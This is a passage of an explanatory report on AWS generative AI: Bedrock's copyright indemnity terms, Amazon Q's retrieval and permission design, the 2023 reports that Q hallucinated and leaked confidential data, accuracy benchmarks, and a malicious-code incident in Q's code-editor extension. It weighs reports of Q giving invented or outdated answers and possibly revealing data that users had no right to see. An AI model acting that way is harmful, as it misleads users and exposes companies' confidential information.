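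The copyright cover is connected to the watermark because it excludes customers who breach their agreement with AWS. AWS forbids customers to remove identifying metadata, so an agency that strips it to make its pictures load faster may be in breach. The agency could then lose AWS's defence against a photographer's claim, although the metadata had nothing to do with the alleged copying. The tuning exclusion applies only if the tuning caused the infringement, but AWS put no such condition on breaches of the agreement. AWS might never use the clause against a harmless slip, but customers can rely only on its goodwill.

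To use the cover, a customer must notify AWS promptly in writing, let AWS control the defence, cooperate at AWS's expense and supply enough records to show that it qualifies. AWS needs the customer's consent to settle, which the customer can't unreasonably withhold. Customers could easily fail to meet the records requirement, because Bedrock does not store their prompts or pictures. This is good for privacy, but customers have to arrange their own storage. An agency that hasn't done so may be unable to show which prompts it used when a claim arrives two years later.

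The agency's clients are in a weaker position. AWS promises to defend the customer and its employees, officers and directors, but not a client that publishes the agency's advertisement. If a photographer sues the client, and the client then demands its costs from the agency, section 50.10 doesn't appear to cover that demand either, because it covers claims by people who say the output infringes their own rights, and the client would be trying to recover its costs.

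### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google had made similar offers earlier in 2023, and Amazon had already promised to protect users of CodeWhisperer, its coding assistant. In September, Microsoft said it would defend business customers against copyright claims over its Copilot assistants and pay any judgment or settlement, provided they had used the built-in filters. In November it extended the promise to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. In October, Google made one promise about its training data and another about output, but the promise about output did not protect customers who set out to infringe.

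The three offers were similar, but Microsoft's was better for customers who wanted a model that their cloud provider hadn't made. It covered OpenAI's models, whereas Amazon's offer for direct use of Bedrock covered only Amazon's own. Amazon had reason to be cautious, because Bedrock carried models from half a dozen companies and Amazon could not vouch for how each had collected its data. Still, Selipsky had promoted Bedrock that week for its choice of models, and customers who chose Claude or Llama did not get Amazon's copyright cover.

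### The services on the list in 2026

The list of covered services grew well beyond Titan. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a version dated 20 August 2026 that added AWS DevOps Agent and AWS Security Agent. (ConductAtlas counts Amazon Quick as a third addition, but it was already on the previous list.) The August list includes:

- Amazon's Nova models, including models that customers build with Nova Forge;
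- the Titan text, image and embedding models (embedding models turn text or pictures into numbers for searching);
- Amazon Q, Amazon Quick and the coding tool Kiro;
- AWS Transform, Amazon Lex and Amazon Personalize;
- AWS HealthScribe and Amazon Bio Discovery;
- four Amazon Connect products.

AWS excludes the free tiers of Kiro and Amazon Q Developer from its copyright cover, as well as the academic tier of Bio Discovery. The list of covered services still has no models from other companies.

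Titan Image Generator was still on AWS's list of covered services seven weeks after its scheduled closing date. This matters to anyone still using its pictures, because a copyright claim can arrive long after publication. AWS covers the "generally available" features of the services it names, and the clause is unclear about whether a picture stays covered after the model that made it has closed. The picture probably does stay covered, since AWS left Titan on the list.

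## Amazon Q, from the promise of built-in security to the reports of errors and after

Amazon Q was the first large test of Selipsky's claim that security works better when a company designs it in from the start. Amazon gave the name to two main assistants. One was for developers and IT staff who build on AWS, and could explain how a service works, diagnose a network fault or carry out a coding task. In its launch press release, Amazon described this assistant as "trained on 17 years of AWS knowledge and experience". The other answered employees' questions from their own company's documents, and could draft an email or open a support ticket. AWS later named the two Amazon Q Developer and Amazon Q Business.

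Q was free during the preview. *Amazon Joins Chatbot Fray*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, lists planned prices of $20 a month for the basic chatbot and $25 for a version that also wrote code and fixed technical faults.

### How Q Business answers a question

Q Business came with more than 40 connectors, which are ready-made links to systems such as Google Drive, Microsoft 365 and Salesforce. An administrator chooses the sources, and Q builds a searchable index of their contents. Indexing takes a few minutes to a few hours, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Q, a new generative AI-powered assistant (preview)*. The connectors can also copy each document's access list, which records who may open it.

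To answer a question, Q uses retrieval-augmented generation. AWS's *Key concepts of Amazon Q Business* defines this as finding relevant documents and giving them, with the question, to a large language model that writes the answer. Suppose a saleswoman at a medical-equipment firm asks what discount she can offer a hospital:

1. She signs in with her usual company login, which identifies her and the groups she belongs to.
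2. Q searches the index and finds the price list, a sales guide from 2021 that allows 15%, and a finance memo from last month that cuts the limit to 10%.
3. Q checks the access lists. Only directors may open the memo, so Q drops it.
4. The language model reads the question, the price list and the guide, and writes that she can offer 15%.
5. Q shows her the answer with a link to the guide.

The answer is wrong even though the permission check worked correctly. The check made the answer worse by excluding a memo she is not allowed to see, which would have corrected it. If she follows the link, she can confirm that the guide allows 15%, but not that the guide is still in force. The model could also misread a document that is up to date.

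In March 2026, after several failures of its shopping website, Amazon blamed one of them on an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki" (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The agent may not have been Q, but the weakness is the same, since an outdated page can mislead an assistant without any security breach.

The permission check also depends on access lists being complete and up to date. AWS's *How Amazon Q Business connector crawls Confluence (Cloud) ACLs*, a guide to connecting the company-wiki product Confluence, warns that Q treats documents as public if the customer indexes them without access lists. Q also receives changes to the lists only when the connector next runs. If the personnel department restricts a page on Monday and the connector next runs on Friday, Q may use the page to answer anyone's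 question until then.

### The promises

Amazon promised in the press release that employees' results would "only include information that the user has access to view", and that it would never train the underlying models on business customers' content. It also said that Q gives answers "accurate and faithful to the source material and knowledge a customer provides it".

The design can support the promise about access as long as the lists are complete and current, but the promise about accuracy goes much further than the design allows. The saleswoman's 15% matches its source and is still inaccurate, and the language model sometimes invents things that aren't in the source. AWS was more careful in its blog post of the same day, which said that restricting answers to company information "helps mitigate hallucinations". Administrators could also let Q add knowledge from the model itself, which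 allowed it to answer more questions but removed some of that protection.

### The leaked documents

Three days after the launch, the technology newsletter Platformer published *Amazon's Q has 'severe hallucinations' and leaks confidential data in public preview*, a report on internal Amazon documents. According to the documents, Q was "experiencing severe hallucinations and leaking confidential data", including the locations of AWS data centres, internal discount programmes and unreleased features. An employee had marked the incident "sev 2", a level that justifies paging engineers at night and having them work through the weekend.

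Another internal document, about Q's wrong answers, warned that Q could "return harmful or inappropriate responses", such as out-of-date security information that might put customers' accounts at risk. Platformer remarked that these risks were typical of large language models, all of which sometimes give wrong or inappropriate answers.

Amazon told Platformer that employees were sharing feedback through internal channels, as was standard practice, and that "no security issue was identified as a result of that feedback". After the story appeared, Amazon said in a second statement that "Amazon Q has not leaked confidential information."

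### Error or disclosure

Hallucinating and leaking are different failures. Suppose Q gave a user the address of an AWS data centre in Ohio. If no such building exists, Q made an error but revealed no secret. If the building exists and Q took the address from an internal document, Q disclosed a secret to any user who had no right to know it, unless the address was already public. DCD, a data-centre trade publication, pointed out that WikiLeaks had published internal Amazon documents in 2018 that showed where the company's data centres were in 2015.

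The published excerpts don't include Q's answers, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened. It also matters who received the answers. An Amazon employee who works on an unreleased feature may be entitled to read about it, but revealing the feature to a customer in the public preview would be a serious breach.

The excerpts also don't make clear whether the employees were using the assistant for developers or one connected to Amazon's own files. If the secrets were in the developer assistant's training data, permission checks on documents would have done little to protect them, because those checks don't remove what a model has already learned. In the press release, Amazon listed documentation and best practices among the assistant's areas of expertise but didn't say whether it had trained the assistant on internal material.

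The "sev 2" label shows that at least one employee thought the problem urgent. But an employee can apply a label before anyone has investigated, so it doesn't confirm that data leaked. Amazon's denial was categorical, but the company had an obvious interest in making it and did not explain how it had checked.

The evidence that Q gave wrong answers is much stronger than the evidence that it leaked data. Amazon staff had warned about wrong answers in writing, and AWS had acknowledged the general problem in its launch blog post. Platformer remarked that all language models make mistakes, which is a fair defence of Q's wrong answers but would not excuse disclosing data that Q was supposed to withhold.

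Platformer gave no error rate. Ten bad answers would be alarming in 50 questions and unremarkable in 50,000.

### What the later stories added

DCD reproduced more of Platformer's excerpts. Q had reportedly given misleading answers about digital sovereignty, which concerns where data may be stored and whose laws apply to it. One employee wrote on Slack that they had seen apparent hallucinations that might "induce cardiac incidents in Legal". The remark is a joke about Amazon's lawyers, but it is also the closest the published excerpts come to a first-hand account of Q's errors.

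IT Brew's *Q, Amazon’s new generative AI, is reportedly ‘experiencing severe hallucinations’* attributed the same denial to a named spokesperson, Ryan C. Peters, and gave no new evidence about Q's answers. It also reported that Amazon had called engineers at night and made them work the weekend. Platformer had said only that a "sev 2" incident warrants that kind of response.

On 3 December, Business Insider's *Amazon's AI chatbot, Q, might be in the throes of a mental* (2023) added a correction saying that some of the problems employees had mentioned were hypothetical scenarios, but it did not identify which ones. The Batch's article reports that Amazon's spokespeople called the leaks in particular "hypothetical". If they were right, the employees were describing what Q might disclose, and "leaking" was the wrong word. The same article attributes the leak scenarios to "internal tests" but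 gives no details of them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the episode in its monitor of AI incidents. The text of the entry, *Amazon's AI Chatbot Q Leaks Confidential Data Due to Hallucinations*, is marked as AI-generated. It presents the leak as a fact and classes the episode partly as "injury or harm to persons", because it says bad legal advice could cause health issues. This evidently comes from a literal reading of the joke about cardiac incidents. Business Insider had already turned the joke into a claim about "bad legal advice", which may be where the error began. The OECD warns readers not to report the monitor's contents as its official view.

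All five accounts depend on the same leak, so together they are hardly stronger evidence than Platformer's story alone.

### General release and measured accuracy

AWS made both assistants generally available on 30 April 2024, according to its *Announcing the general availability of Amazon Q Business and Amazon Q Apps* (2024) and *Amazon Q Developer is now generally available* (2024). In the accompanying press release, Amazon said that Q Business had beaten "all published results for other assistants" on correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness. It named three sets of test questions, on general topics, finance and technology, but gave no scores. Customers can't tell from a ranking how often to expect a failure, and the 85% figure for Guardrails has the same limitation.

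Amazon reported that Q Developer solved 13.82% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real problems in software projects, and 20.33% in a smaller version. Amazon called these the highest scores of any software development assistant at the time. The scores measure how well Q Developer changes code, not whether it gives the out-of-date security advice that worried Amazon's staff.

Amazon also reported that developers at National Australia Bank accepted 50% of Q's code suggestions and those at BT Group accepted 37%. These figures suggest that developers found Q useful, but a developer can accept a suggestion that later turns out to be wrong.

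In April 2025 AWS added a check for hallucinations to Q Business. AWS's *Amazon Q Business launches support for hallucination mitigation in chat responses* (2025) acknowledges that the models could still hallucinate. If the check finds with high confidence that an answer conflicts with the company's data, Q rewrites the answer during the conversation. Like the grounding check in Guardrails, this check would leave the saleswoman's 15% alone.

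Many customers may never have used the check. According to AWS's *Using global controls in Amazon Q Business*, it is off by default and can't run alongside chat orchestration, a feature that is on by default and automatically directs each request to the right data source or outside tool. An administrator who wants the check therefore has to turn off chat orchestration and accept slower answers. The check also doesn't cover answers drawn from tables or from transcripts of audio and video.

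Another default setting weakens the launch promise. In applications created since 31 October 2024, employees can switch off the company's data sources and question the language model directly, unless an administrator removes the option. The model's answers are then not based on company documents.

### Malicious code in the developer extension

In July 2025 AWS disclosed a different kind of security failure. An intruder had added malicious code to Q Developer's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, and AWS had distributed it to customers in version 1.84.0. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a mistake in the malicious code stopped it from running, so it did not change AWS's services or customers' systems. AWS withdrew version 1.84.0, replaced it with 1.85.0 and told customers to remove the old version.

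This episode is better evidence against Amazon's security claims than Platformer's report, because AWS itself confirmed that the hostile code reached customers. AWS's checks before release did not catch the code, and customers escaped harm because the intruder had made a mistake. Permission checks inside an assistant do not protect customers if the assistant's own software contains hostile code. The episode does not support Platformer's report, however, because it involved neither a wrong answer nor a document shown to the wrong employee.

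In June 2026, AWS disclosed two more flaws affecting the Q Developer plugins. At least one affected only versions of the underlying software before 1.65.0, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026).

### Quick and Kiro

AWS has since been replacing both assistants. On 9 October 2025 it announced Quick Suite, a chatbot and set of AI agents for office work, and said it would encourage Q Business customers to switch to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Reboots AI Agent for Workers, Taking on ChatGPT, Copilot* (2025). According to AWS's *Amazon Q Business availability change*, which calls the successor Amazon Quick, Q Business would take no new customers from 31 July 2026. Existing customers still get bug fixes and security updates, but AWS no longer considers requests for new features.

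Moving from Q Business to Quick can undo some of the protection that customers had set up. A company can connect its old Q index to Quick, but the topics and phrases it had blocked in Q do not carry over. If the company doesn't use IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for managing staff logins, all its Quick users automatically get access to the connected index. AWS acknowledges that the company then loses distinctions between employees that Q Business had enforced. AWS tells these customers to divide their documents into separate collections and set permissions for each, because otherwise someone like the saleswoman at the medical-equipment firm might be able to see the finance memo.

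Quick is stricter than Q Business when a customer sets up access lists in it from the beginning. For files in S3, Amazon's storage service, Q Business lets every user see folders that the access list doesn't mention, while Quick hides any document without an entry. AWS added these controls to Quick for S3 in April 2026, according to its *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for ACL support for S3* (2026). For Google Drive collections that an administrator manages, Quick also checks an employee's permissions when she asks a question, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*. This should reduce the delay that could leave Q Business relying on an old access list.

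By 30 November 2026 Amazon was calling the product AWS Quick, the name used in *AWS Quick’s new AI-native productivity tools transform how work gets done* (Thakkar, 2026). That day the product gained a set of office programs and a link to Kiro, AWS's newer coding tool, according to *AWS introduces AI-native office suite and Kiro integration for Quick* (Dotson, 2026).

Kiro replaces most of Q Developer. It works from a written specification of what the developer wants, and plans and checks changes across a whole project. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*, AWS stopped accepting new Q Developer sign-ups on 15 May 2026 and will end support for the paid subscriptions and the plugins for programming software on 30 April 2027. Existing subscribers can still add users, but AWS offers its newest coding models only in Kiro. The Q command-line tool, which developers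 use by typing instructions in a text window, is now Kiro CLI, according to Real Python's *Amazon Q Developer*.

AWS still uses the Q Developer name in its console and mobile app, on its website and documentation pages, and in the versions for Slack and Microsoft Teams. It has announced no end date for those.
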